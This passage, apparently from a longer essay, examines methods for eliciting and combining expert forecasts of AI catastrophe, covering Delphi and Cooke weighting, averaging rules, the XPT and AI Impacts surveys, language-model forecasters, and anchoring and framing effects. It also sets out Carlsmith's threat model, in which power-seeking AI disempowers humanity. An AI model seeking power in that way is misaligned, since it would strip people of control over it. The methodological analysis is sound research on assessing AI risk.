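The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield method, in which the experts meet and must agree on one answer. The facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so an expert can accept the group's answer without giving up her own opinion. The method makes good use of the experts' reasons, but a senior or persuasive person can sway the result, which also depends heavily on the facilitator.

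In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts give their answers in writing, without meeting. They then read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually for two or three rounds. Their answers tend to move closer together, perhaps because they learn from each other or because they are reluctant to differ from the group.

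*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts from around the world assessed 24 AI risks in late 2025. They judged that, with business as usual, 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so these figures are not comparable with estimates of extinction risk. The chance of at least one such catastrophe is also unclear, because it would be above 85% if the 18 risks were independent but could be little more than 10% if they always happened together.

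Roger Cooke, a mathematician formerly at Delft University of Technology, weights experts by their test results instead. In his *classical model*, each expert gives quantiles for ten or more "seed questions" from the field, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. With 20 seed questions, about one true value should fall below a well-calibrated expert's 5% quantile, nine between the 5% quantile and the median, nine between the median and the 95% quantile, and one above the 95% quantile.

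The calibration score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would stray at least this far from the expected pattern by chance. An expert with 3, 7, 8 and 2 true values in the four regions scores about 0.27. One with five in each region scores about 0.00014, because half the true values fell outside ranges that should have contained nine in ten. Cooke multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, and the product is the expert's weight. The score for narrowness varies much less between experts, so calibration usually determines who gets the most weight. If these two experts' ranges were equally narrow, the first would get nearly 2,000 times the weight of the second. Experts who score below a cutoff get no weight, and one or two people often account for almost all of the result.

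Judging the weights on the questions that set them would be circular, so researchers hold back some seed questions, set the weights with the others, and check whether the weighted answer does better than a plain average on the ones they held back. The decision analyst Robert Clemen did this in 2008 for 14 earlier studies, leaving out one question at a time, and found no clear advantage for weighting. Cooke objected that this test was unfair because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises her weight for that same question. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke held back larger sets of questions in 33 more recent studies, and weighting did better than the plain average in 26 of them. If weighting made no difference, a result that lopsided would happen less than once in 1,000 times.

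Weighting experts probably helps when good seed questions exist, although one of the two people who ran the larger test invented the method. Such questions are hard to find for an AI catastrophe. An analyst could ask experts to predict next year's benchmark scores or spending on chips, but those who predict well may have no special insight into whether people can control a system more capable than themselves.

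### Averaging 0.1%, 1% and 30%

Without weights, the facilitator still has to choose a kind of average. Suppose three experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 30%. Their mean is 10.4% and their median is 1%. A third option is the *geometric mean of odds*. She converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the three odds together, takes the cube root and converts the result back to a probability:

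∛(0.00100 × 0.0101 × 0.429) ≈ 0.0163, or a probability of 1.6%.

The three methods respond very differently when one expert becomes more extreme.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 30% | 10.4% | 1% | 1.6% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 90% | 30.4% | 1% | 4.3% |
| One in a billion, 1%, 30% | 10.3% | 1% | 0.016% |

The mean is appropriate if the facilitator thinks that one of the experts is right but has no idea which. She then gives each a one-third chance of being right, so her probability is the sum of a third of 0.1%, a third of 1% and a third of 30%. The highest forecast contributes 96% of the total, so replacing the 0.1% forecast with one in a billion would barely change the mean.

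The median is useful for finding out what the middle expert thinks. Joke answers, typing errors and fanatics' estimates hardly affect it, but it also hardly changes when a sensible expert learns something alarming and raises their estimate from 30% to 90%.

The geometric mean of odds fits well with Bayesian updating. Suppose all three experts see new evidence that they agree is ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each multiplies her odds by ten, so the combined odds also go up tenfold, and the combined probability rises from 1.6% to 14%. The facilitator gets the same 14% if she combines the original forecasts first and then updates. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives 30% if she updates first and 54% if she combines first.

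This method has also done well in practice. In a 2014 study, Ville Satopää and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the forecasters' odds, which is equivalent, and then moved the result away from 50%. This beat simpler averages on questions from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. The adjustment makes sense when each forecaster has different evidence, because together they know more than any one of them. But few tournament questions concern events with a probability of one in a thousand, where the choice of average matters most.

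### The dispute over "dissolving" AI risk

"'Dissolving' AI Risk", a 2022 competition essay by a writer using the name Froolow, combines many people's estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe. It uses the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's division of the path to catastrophe into six steps, each with a probability that depends on the earlier ones. Froolow collected people's probabilities for the steps and ran a simulation that drew values from their answers and multiplied them. Most runs gave a low risk, because one low value among six is enough to make the product small, but a few gave a very high one. He summarised the runs by their geometric mean of odds, which gave a risk of about 1.6%, far below their ordinary mean.

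The title refers to a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why nobody has found alien civilisations. Multiplying single best guesses suggests that the galaxy is full of them. Allowing for the uncertainty in each guess still gives a large average number of civilisations, but also a good chance that there are none. Froolow hoped to dissolve the alarming estimates of AI risk in the same way.

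Critics replied that the comparison fails because the quantity he was estimating is itself a probability. The analyst who suspected a hidden flaw in her reactor design put the chance of an accident next year at about 1 in 917, the mean of her estimates with and without the flaw. The geometric mean of odds would give about 1 in 6,300, and if she insured many different designs at that price, each with its own 10% chance of a flaw, she would go bankrupt. The critics are right that when the spread represents one person's uncertainty about the size of a risk, her probability for the event has to be the mean.

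Froolow's simulation is still informative about where the risk lies. If most of the runs are fairly safe and a few are very dangerous, research that could show which kind of world we live in is worth more than if every run gave a 10% risk.

A simulation like this should also keep each person's answers together. Suppose half the respondents give 90% to each of two steps and the other half give 10% to each. Multiplying each person's two answers and averaging the results gives 41%. Drawing the two answers from different people at random lowers the average to 25%.

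The choice is harder when the three numbers come from three people. If they share the same general picture but have different evidence, the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to combine their estimates. If they hold rival theories and at most one is right, the arithmetic mean of their probabilities is better. Disagreement about AI looks more like the second case, which favours the arithmetic mean. But that mean depends heavily on how many people with high estimates took part.

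### Scoring forecasts by other forecasts

Proper scoring rules don't work for forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts or pay the forecasters. In 2021 the economist Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues proposed *reciprocal scoring* for such questions. The organisers divide forecasters into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast.

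The reasoning is that if a forecaster knows the other group is skilled, careful and trying to do the same thing, her best prediction of its answer is her own most accurate estimate, since she should expect the others to reach it too. When Karger and his colleagues tried the method on questions with checkable answers, forecasters rewarded in this way were about as accurate as forecasters rewarded for their accuracy.

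The method assumes that no forecaster thinks she knows better than the others. Suppose one believes the risk is 10% because of an argument that she expects most people to miss, and she expects the other group's median to be 2%. She earns the most by answering 2%, so her insight is lost. The method also assumes that there is no easier number to agree on. If everyone has read the same newspaper story giving 10%, they can all answer 10% and collect their rewards without thinking about AI.

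### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, used predictions of other people's forecasts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts on subjects related to existential risk or superforecasters, people with excellent records on questions that resolve within about two years. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. They also predicted the other participants' forecasts, and the institute paid bonuses for accurate predictions and for persuasive explanations.

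The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports forecasts of catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, defined as a world population below 5,000. For all causes together, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3% among AI experts, about eight times the 0.38% among superforecasters. Few people changed their minds, despite months of discussion and the money offered for persuading others.

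Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of disaster from every source. This favours the lower estimates if skill at predicting forecasts is a sign of good judgement. But the result could also arise because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Someone whose own estimate is close to the group's median will then predict that median well without any special skill, while someone with an unusually high estimate will predict it badly even if her estimate is right.

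Participants who gave high estimates for the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war, though these risks have little in common technically. This suggests that part of the disagreement comes from general views about how fragile the world is, and machine learning experts have no special authority on that.

### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

The XPT asked a few people to think at length, while AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asks thousands of researchers for a quick answer. AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the fourth round, which the project carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

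According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. In one question, it asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. In 2023 the median had been 5% and the mean 16.2%.

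The doubling of the median probably overstates how much opinion changed, because the mean rose only slightly. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people change their answers. In 2024, across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached that figure. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, puts the share in 2023 at between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording. The two rounds also had different respondents, and the response rate fell from 15% to 10%.

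The median doesn't show how widely the researchers disagree. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) notes that the answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%. Because the data include both extremes, anyone calculating a geometric mean of odds must first alter some of the answers.

The question is also broader than the XPT's. It has no deadline, and it includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose their power. Each difference should raise the estimate, so the XPT's 3% and AI Impacts' 10% could both be accurate.

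In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace calls the results rough estimates and gives a reason for collecting them that is more modest than forecasting. People had often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, which would have been very reassuring if true. A survey can refute that claim even if none of the respondents can forecast the future.

### A standing panel

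*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. The institute asks them for forecasts about AI every month. It offers the panel as an alternative to a survey that takes 21 months to appear, which is a poor way to follow a fast-moving field. Because the panel continues from month to month, the institute can also see whether people change their minds, whereas a change between two separate surveys may come from a change in who answered.

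The groups disagree about ordinary progress as well as disasters. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. The experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%. The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

One of LEAP's questions shows how easily readers can mistake a prediction about opinions for a prediction about the world. The Forecasting Research Institute described several scenarios for AI in 2030. No instrument can measure which scenario will be closest to reality, so the institute asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each one. The average answer for the rapid-progress scenario was 23%, which the institute's report at first presented as the probability of that scenario. The institute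 later corrected the wording after criticism from readers, including the blogger titotal, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

The average would be 23% if every panelist were certain that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress, even though all of them would then rule out a majority for it. It would also be 23% if every panelist saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would choose rapid progress and a 77% chance that nobody would. Only in the second case is 23% an estimate of how likely the panel is to decide that progress was rapid.

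### Who gets asked

Estimates depend heavily on who gives them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard University event on AI existential risk answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' question. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2% in 2023. The wording differed slightly and more than two years had passed, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people who expect AI to be harmless rarely attend such events.

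Interviews with insiders have the same selection problem. The nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative. Many came from safety teams, and most of those who agreed to talk had something they wanted to say.

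Critics of the larger studies point to participants' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and counts AI among the main threats to humanity. In the XPT, 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters said they had attended an effective-altruism meetup. Suppose, for illustration, that people who attend such meetups give an average estimate of 10% and everybody else gives 2%. The experts would then average 5.4% and the superforecasters 2.7%, a twofold gap unrelated to expertise.

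The meetups can't explain the whole gap between experts and superforecasters. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that the experts also gave a much higher chance of extinction from nuclear war, 0.55% compared with the superforecasters' 0.074%. People in effective altruism usually rate that danger low. Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders, puts the chance of nuclear war causing an existential catastrophe within a century at 0.1%. It is also unclear how much the meetups made people worry about AI and how much people went because they were already worried.

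Dropout may also have affected the estimates. Another reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out of the XPT, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Superforecasters enjoy forecasting tournaments, but experts who spend months of their spare time debating existential risk with strangers are probably unusual in other ways. If the experts who left found the subject far-fetched, the remaining experts' estimates are too high.

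AI Impacts has faced similar complaints. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the 2023 survey for its links to effective altruism and for how it framed its questions. Grace answers the charge about participation by pointing out that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that the project paid respondents about $50 each, and that 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. It is therefore unlikely that many sceptics quit when they saw the question about extinction.

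Her best evidence comes from a question about how much respondents had already thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median risk was also 5%. These people are unlikely to have joined the survey because they were worried about the subject, so their answers are good evidence against the claim that activists produced the result. But it also raises the question of how informative the 5% is, if people who had barely considered the subject give the same answer as everyone else.

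A response rate of 10% still leaves room for bias. If all the researchers who ignored the invitation would have said 0.1%, the median for the whole field would be 0.1%. That assumption is absurd, but we can't tell from the survey's data how far to lower the estimate. Grace compared the known characteristics of respondents and nonrespondents. Women were about a third less likely than average to take part and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, but their median risk was higher, so correcting for their underrepresentation would raise the estimate. The survey probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on. These people know the newest systems best, but their jobs and shares depend on those systems.

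### Language models as experts

Experts are expensive and slow to answer, and it is hard to find enough of them. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated probabilities from experts among the main drawbacks of Bayesian networks. Language models can answer many questions at almost no cost, and some of the cyberattack estimates described earlier already used them as experts.

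Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times at each available setting. He also asked each model for a 90% range and the most likely cause. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers in 2023. Loss of control over AI was given as the most likely cause in 88% of the answers.

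These models learned from much the same text, including published surveys of AI researchers, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. Their agreement is therefore probably weaker evidence than agreement among 241 people who had each studied the problem separately.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors of *n* forecasters have a correlation of *r* with one another, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, their average is only as accurate as that of

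*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, which is a guess, the result is 2. Adding another thousand models would barely change it. The formula applies equally to human experts who have read the same books.

The cheapest models gave a typical estimate of about 7%, and the most expensive about 13%. Price roughly tracks capability, so the higher estimates may come from better recognition of danger, or from different habits learned in training. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its best estimate but raised the top of its range. Estimates from models released after early March 2026 agreed more closely than those from older models, which could come from better judgement or from more shared training data.

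An analyst could use Cooke's test to check whether simulated experts deserve any weight, by giving them seed questions and scoring their ranges as she would a person's. She would need questions whose answers became known only after the models' training ended, because a model that had memorised the answers would look well calibrated.

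## Anchoring and the wording of the question

A person's estimate of a risk depends partly on how the question is worded, and above all on any numbers that come with it, although the XPT and the AI Impacts surveys treated each answer as a measure of what the respondent believed. *Anchoring* is the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number that a person has just seen or considered, even when the number is unrelated to the subject.

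### The wheel of fortune

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel of fortune that they had rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. People watched the wheel spin, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

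A simple measure of anchoring is the gap between the two groups' medians divided by the gap between the two anchors. Here it is 20/55, or 36%. It would be 0% if people ignored the wheel and 100% if they repeated the number it showed. When Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman tried other general-knowledge questions in 1995, the measure averaged about 49%.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor, move towards values that seem more plausible, and stop too soon. This explanation fits cases where people supply the anchor themselves. For example, many Americans who are asked when George Washington became president start from 1776 and work forwards.

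Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed in 1997 that anchors work through memory. To decide whether the true figure could be 65%, a person looks for facts that support that figure, and those facts are still in mind when she makes her own estimate. Someone asked whether the risk from AI is above 10% may think of AI agents breaking into companies, while someone asked whether it is above one in a million may think of failed doomsday predictions. All of these facts can be true, but each person has considered only some of them. Both explanations are probably partly right.

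Anchoring is among the most reliable findings in psychology, at least when people have to compare the anchor with the answer. In 2014 the Many Labs collaboration repeated four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions with 36 groups, totalling more than 6,000 people, and found large effects. The effects of numbers that people merely happen to see, such as the one in a restaurant's name, have replicated much less reliably. A figure printed in a questionnaire is therefore more likely to distort the answers than one that respondents saw in a headline last week.

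Expertise reduces anchoring only a little. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, inspect a house and value it. The agents all received the same information except for the asking price, which the experimenters varied. The agents' valuations moved by 41% of the difference in asking price, compared with 48% for business students, and the agents denied that the asking price had influenced them. A small shift might have been reasonable, because an asking price, unlike a wheel of fortune, normally contains some information. But these agents could also walk through the house and had sold others like it, while AI researchers have nothing comparable to go on when they estimate the risk of extinction.

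### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The largest known effect of wording on extinction estimates comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT. It questioned 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US according to Williams, who co-wrote one of the institute's posts on the results. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. Both figures were between those of the superforecasters and the experts. In the 2024 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's Karger joked that his first thought was that it could have skipped the experts and asked random people on the internet.

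The institute then gave the same people a different form, which listed ten events with known probabilities, including tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median for extinction by 2100 fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than before. Their median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

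It would be a mistake to treat the new figures as corrections of the old ones. For extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where there are good data, the XPT's experts and superforecasters both gave about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. On the second form, half of the public put the risk from all causes together at least 600 times lower than that. The experiment does show that most respondents had no stable number in mind. The relative sizes of their estimates changed less, with the median for AI at 40% of the median for all causes on the first form and 50% on the second.

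Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a similar hint of how people use percentages. As Karger recalls it, a New York Times podcast interviewer asked her for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, and she said she had to be an optimist. Asked if that meant zero, she said, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." In everyday talk, people mostly use percentages for elections and weather, where 15% is low.

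The second form differed from the first in two ways, since it changed the answer format and also added the examples. The survey covered only two of the four possible combinations:

| Answer format | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | Not tried |
| 1 in X | Not tried | 1 in 15 million |

Either change could account for most of the fall. The examples may have acted as anchors, or people may give large values of X because they know the "1 in X" format from lotteries. To find out, the institute would have to assign people at random to all four combinations of format and examples. If the format is the main cause, people who see "1 in X" without examples should also give tiny estimates. If the examples are, people who see the lightning risk written as 0.0003% should give tiny percentages. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested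 a simpler test with two groups. One would see rare events as percentages, and the other would see common events as odds, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. This would show which influence is stronger, but not how they combine.

Random assignment would also remove a problem caused by giving both forms to the same people. Seeing the question again, now with a list of very unlikely events, may have suggested to them that their first answers were too high.

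The institute varied the examples in later work. When it removed the rarest ones, several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list, according to 80,000 Hours. Karger says these people may be badly calibrated, or they may only mean "as unlikely as anything you can think of". In the second case, their answers are not literal estimates, and an average of them means very little.

Other surveys of the public have produced similar percentages. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* found medians of 1%, 5% and 20% for human extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years among 395 Americans. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, reports that in its earlier work Americans' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. A whole-number percentage scale has nothing between 0% and 1%, so people who think extinction is possible but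 extremely unlikely will often answer 1%, whether they mean one in 200 or one in a billion.

### Whether experts would move as far

By September 2024, when the podcast came out, the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters, though Karger said it might. An employee commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement expected the effect to be smaller for both groups, because most of the experts already held considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

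Another reader replied that a "smaller" drop could still be large, since the public's estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. If the superforecasters' estimates fell by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI would become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000. Changing how the question was asked would then have almost eliminated a gap that months of debate did not close.

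Some evidence counts against an effect this large. The XPT participants answered in percentages, yet they gave 0.004% for natural extinction, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. The format did not stop them from giving very small numbers when they thought the risk was very small. But they could look up a frequency for asteroids, and they could see that little time was left before 2030. For AI by 2100, they had neither a known frequency nor a short time span to guide them.

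Skilled forecasters can also make fine distinctions between low probabilities, within limits. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, and his colleagues found that rounding forecasts to vaguer categories loses information. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which is interested in forecasts of mass atrocities, that the loss was greatest for very small probabilities, and gave 5% against 2% as an example of a distinction that matters. The study used ordinary political forecasts, so it can't show whether anyone can tell one in 10,000 from one in a million by judgement alone.

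### 2042 or 2098

AI researchers give conflicting forecasts when the wording of the question changes. AI Impacts asked them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and in the December 2024 round their combined answers reached a 50% probability in 2042. For the question of when every occupation could be fully automated, they reached 50% in 2098, according to Portfolio.

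Because an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job, so the date for all jobs should be no later than the date for all tasks. Slow adoption doesn't explain the 56-year gap, because in earlier rounds AI Impacts asked respondents to think about what would be feasible and to ignore whether anyone would do it. AI Impacts has generally put the two questions to different people at random, so no individual researcher need be inconsistent, but the gap can hardly come from differences between the people who answered.

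AI Impacts says it is unclear why the gap is so large, and that differences in definition and framing may explain part of it. One possible cause is that, before the question about occupations, respondents in earlier rounds considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and tried to name one that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate gave them a reason to choose a late date, whereas the phrase "every task" doesn't bring such a hard case to mind.

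Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast date for "every task" moved from 2061 to 2042, which news reports treated as a major change of opinion. Choosing a different question changes the date by three times as much. The trend is still informative because it compares answers to the same question. The date itself is much less informative, since a journalist who wants an early or late date can find either in the same survey.

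### Splitting a risk into alternatives

The list of possibilities in a question can change the answer, even when the question contains no numbers. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree for a car that fails to start. It had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". People estimated how many of every 1,000 failures belonged to each branch, and on average they put 78 under "all other problems".

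Other people saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", which should have risen to 468 but rose only to 140. People largely overlooked the causes that were no longer listed and gave their share to the remaining branches. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

Engineers who assign a probability to the catch-all in a risk assessment, which covers everything they have left out, are in the same position as the people with the pruned tree. They will probably set the probability too low.

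In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account called *support theory*. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some *support*, which depends on how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)),

where s stands for support. The central claim is that splitting A into parts usually increases its total support. In one of their studies, people thought that 58% of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. Others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers came to 73%.

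Suppose "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "it does not" has 19, so a person judges the risk to be 5%. Now suppose the question instead lists an AI takeover, a pandemic designed with AI's help and a war set off by AI. If each of these brings as much to mind as the vague original did, their total support is 3 and the person judges the risk to be 3/22, or nearly 14%. They have learned nothing new about AI, though they may have remembered something they should have considered the first time. Support theory describes this change in judgement but does not determine which answer is better.

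The XPT's medians show no obvious sign of this effect. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction was 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war, 0.01% from engineered diseases and about 0.004% from natural causes. These add up to less than 0.5%, while their median for extinction from all causes was 1%. However, medians for separate causes do not have to add up to the median for all causes, and people tend to choose round numbers such as 1%.

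Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in 2005 that remembering more causes is only part of the explanation. When people divide 100% among listed options, they seem to anchor on equal shares, as the principle of indifference would assign, and then adjust too little. This bias was weaker among people who knew the subject well, but leading experts in decision analysis, who design such questions for a living, also showed it.

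A rough way to picture this is as an average of the person's real belief and an equal share. Suppose she believes the risk of catastrophe is 2%, and the equal share has a weight of 20%. With two options, "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", her answer is

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 2% = 11.6%.

The estimated probability of catastrophe is 6.6% when catastrophe is one of four options and 3.6% when it is one of ten. Most surveys about AI extinction ask a yes-or-no question, which pulls answers towards 50%.

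### Splitting a risk into steps

Dividing a risk into alternatives tends to raise the total, because the parts are added. Dividing it into successive steps tends to have the opposite effect, because the parts are multiplied. The best-known estimate of this kind for AI is Joseph Carlsmith's, whose six steps Froolow used in his simulation. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith stated the steps as claims about the period to 2070 and gave them these probabilities:

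| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI systems with advanced abilities that plan and act strategically, at a feasible cost | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that are still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in harmful ways, doing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
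| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. By 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Small revisions to the individual probabilities are enough to produce such an increase. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five claims gives 12%.

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in a review of the report that this way of estimating pushes the answer down. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Almost any event looks improbable if you list enough things that must happen first and give each a moderate probability. Yudkowsky's example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance was about 2%.

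The objection has three parts. People are reluctant to give probabilities near 100%, and over six steps this can greatly lower the final estimate. Six steps at 95% give 74%, but six at 80% give only 26%. People also struggle to judge each step as if the earlier ones had already happened. If Trump has survived four stages, the theory that he was a passing fad is probably wrong, and his chance at the fifth should be much better than it looked in August. Finally, a single chain of steps leaves out other routes to the same outcome.

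The reluctance to use extreme numbers matters little to Carlsmith's estimate. Suppose each of his figures is an average with a 10% weight on 50% and a 90% weight on what he really believed. Undoing this raises the 65% to 67% and the 95% to 100%, but lowers the two figures of 40% to 39%. The product goes from 5.1% to 5.6%. If the method misled him by much, it must have done so in one of the other ways, for instance because 40% is too low for what follows once AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Critics have to argue for that claim with reasons specific to AI, because naming a fallacy isn't enough to establish it.

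The same trick works in reverse. If someone lists four things that must all go right for humanity to keep control and gives each an 80% chance, the chance of disaster comes out at 59%. Soares thinks disaster is the default and safety needs a long series of successes, so he would choose this list, while someone who thinks the reverse would choose Carlsmith's. The choice of list therefore already builds a good part of the conclusion into the estimate.

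A shared structure also doesn't make people's estimates agree. Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to read the report and give their own probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad arrived at 0.00002% and Soares at more than 77%. Superforecasters later estimated the same premises for the company Good Judgment, and their overall figure was around 1% or less. But a shared list of steps can help people find where they disagree. Two people who both accept the first two claims in the table can stop arguing about whether anyone will build such systems and discuss whether they can be made safe.

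### Published estimates as anchors

Later forecasters then read estimates like Carlsmith's. The background material for the XPT's question about AI listed seven earlier estimates from forecasts and surveys, and four were exactly 5%. The AI experts' final median was 3%. One participant, who had given 22%, suspected that others had taken the 10% in Toby Ord's book as the most alarming answer a sensible person could give and were unwilling to go above it. Another thought that perhaps an eighth of their group had copied Carlsmith's six steps and filled in their own numbers. If so, any bias in the structure of those steps would also have affected their estimates.

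The superforecasters had the same list and finished at 0.38%, so the list did not determine the answer. Moving towards a published estimate can also be rational. Ord had spent years studying existential risk, so his opinion is evidence, whereas a number from a wheel of fortune carries no information about Africa.

This becomes a problem when somebody counts that evidence twice. Suppose a researcher would have said 1% on her own, but she reads a published median of 5% and moves 40% of the way towards it, to 2.6%. If a journalist then reports that her figure "broadly supports" the earlier survey, the journalist is treating it as independent evidence when it is partly based on that survey. After several rounds, a field could have a stable consensus that mostly reflects the first published estimate.

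Interviewers risk anchoring the answer whenever they ask for a reaction to somebody else's figure, as Newsnight did when it asked Geoffrey Hinton about 10%. His reply that this was not unreasonable is weaker evidence of his view than the same number offered unprompted. His reply can be checked against the 10% to 20% he had been giving in interviews long before, but most people who answer such questions have no earlier figure on record.

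### Remedies

Warning people about anchoring does little to prevent it. In experiments that Timothy Wilson and colleagues published in 1996, people's estimates still moved towards a number after they were warned that it might influence them. Paying people for accuracy also failed to prevent anchoring in the wheel experiment, so the XPT's bonuses may not have prevented it.

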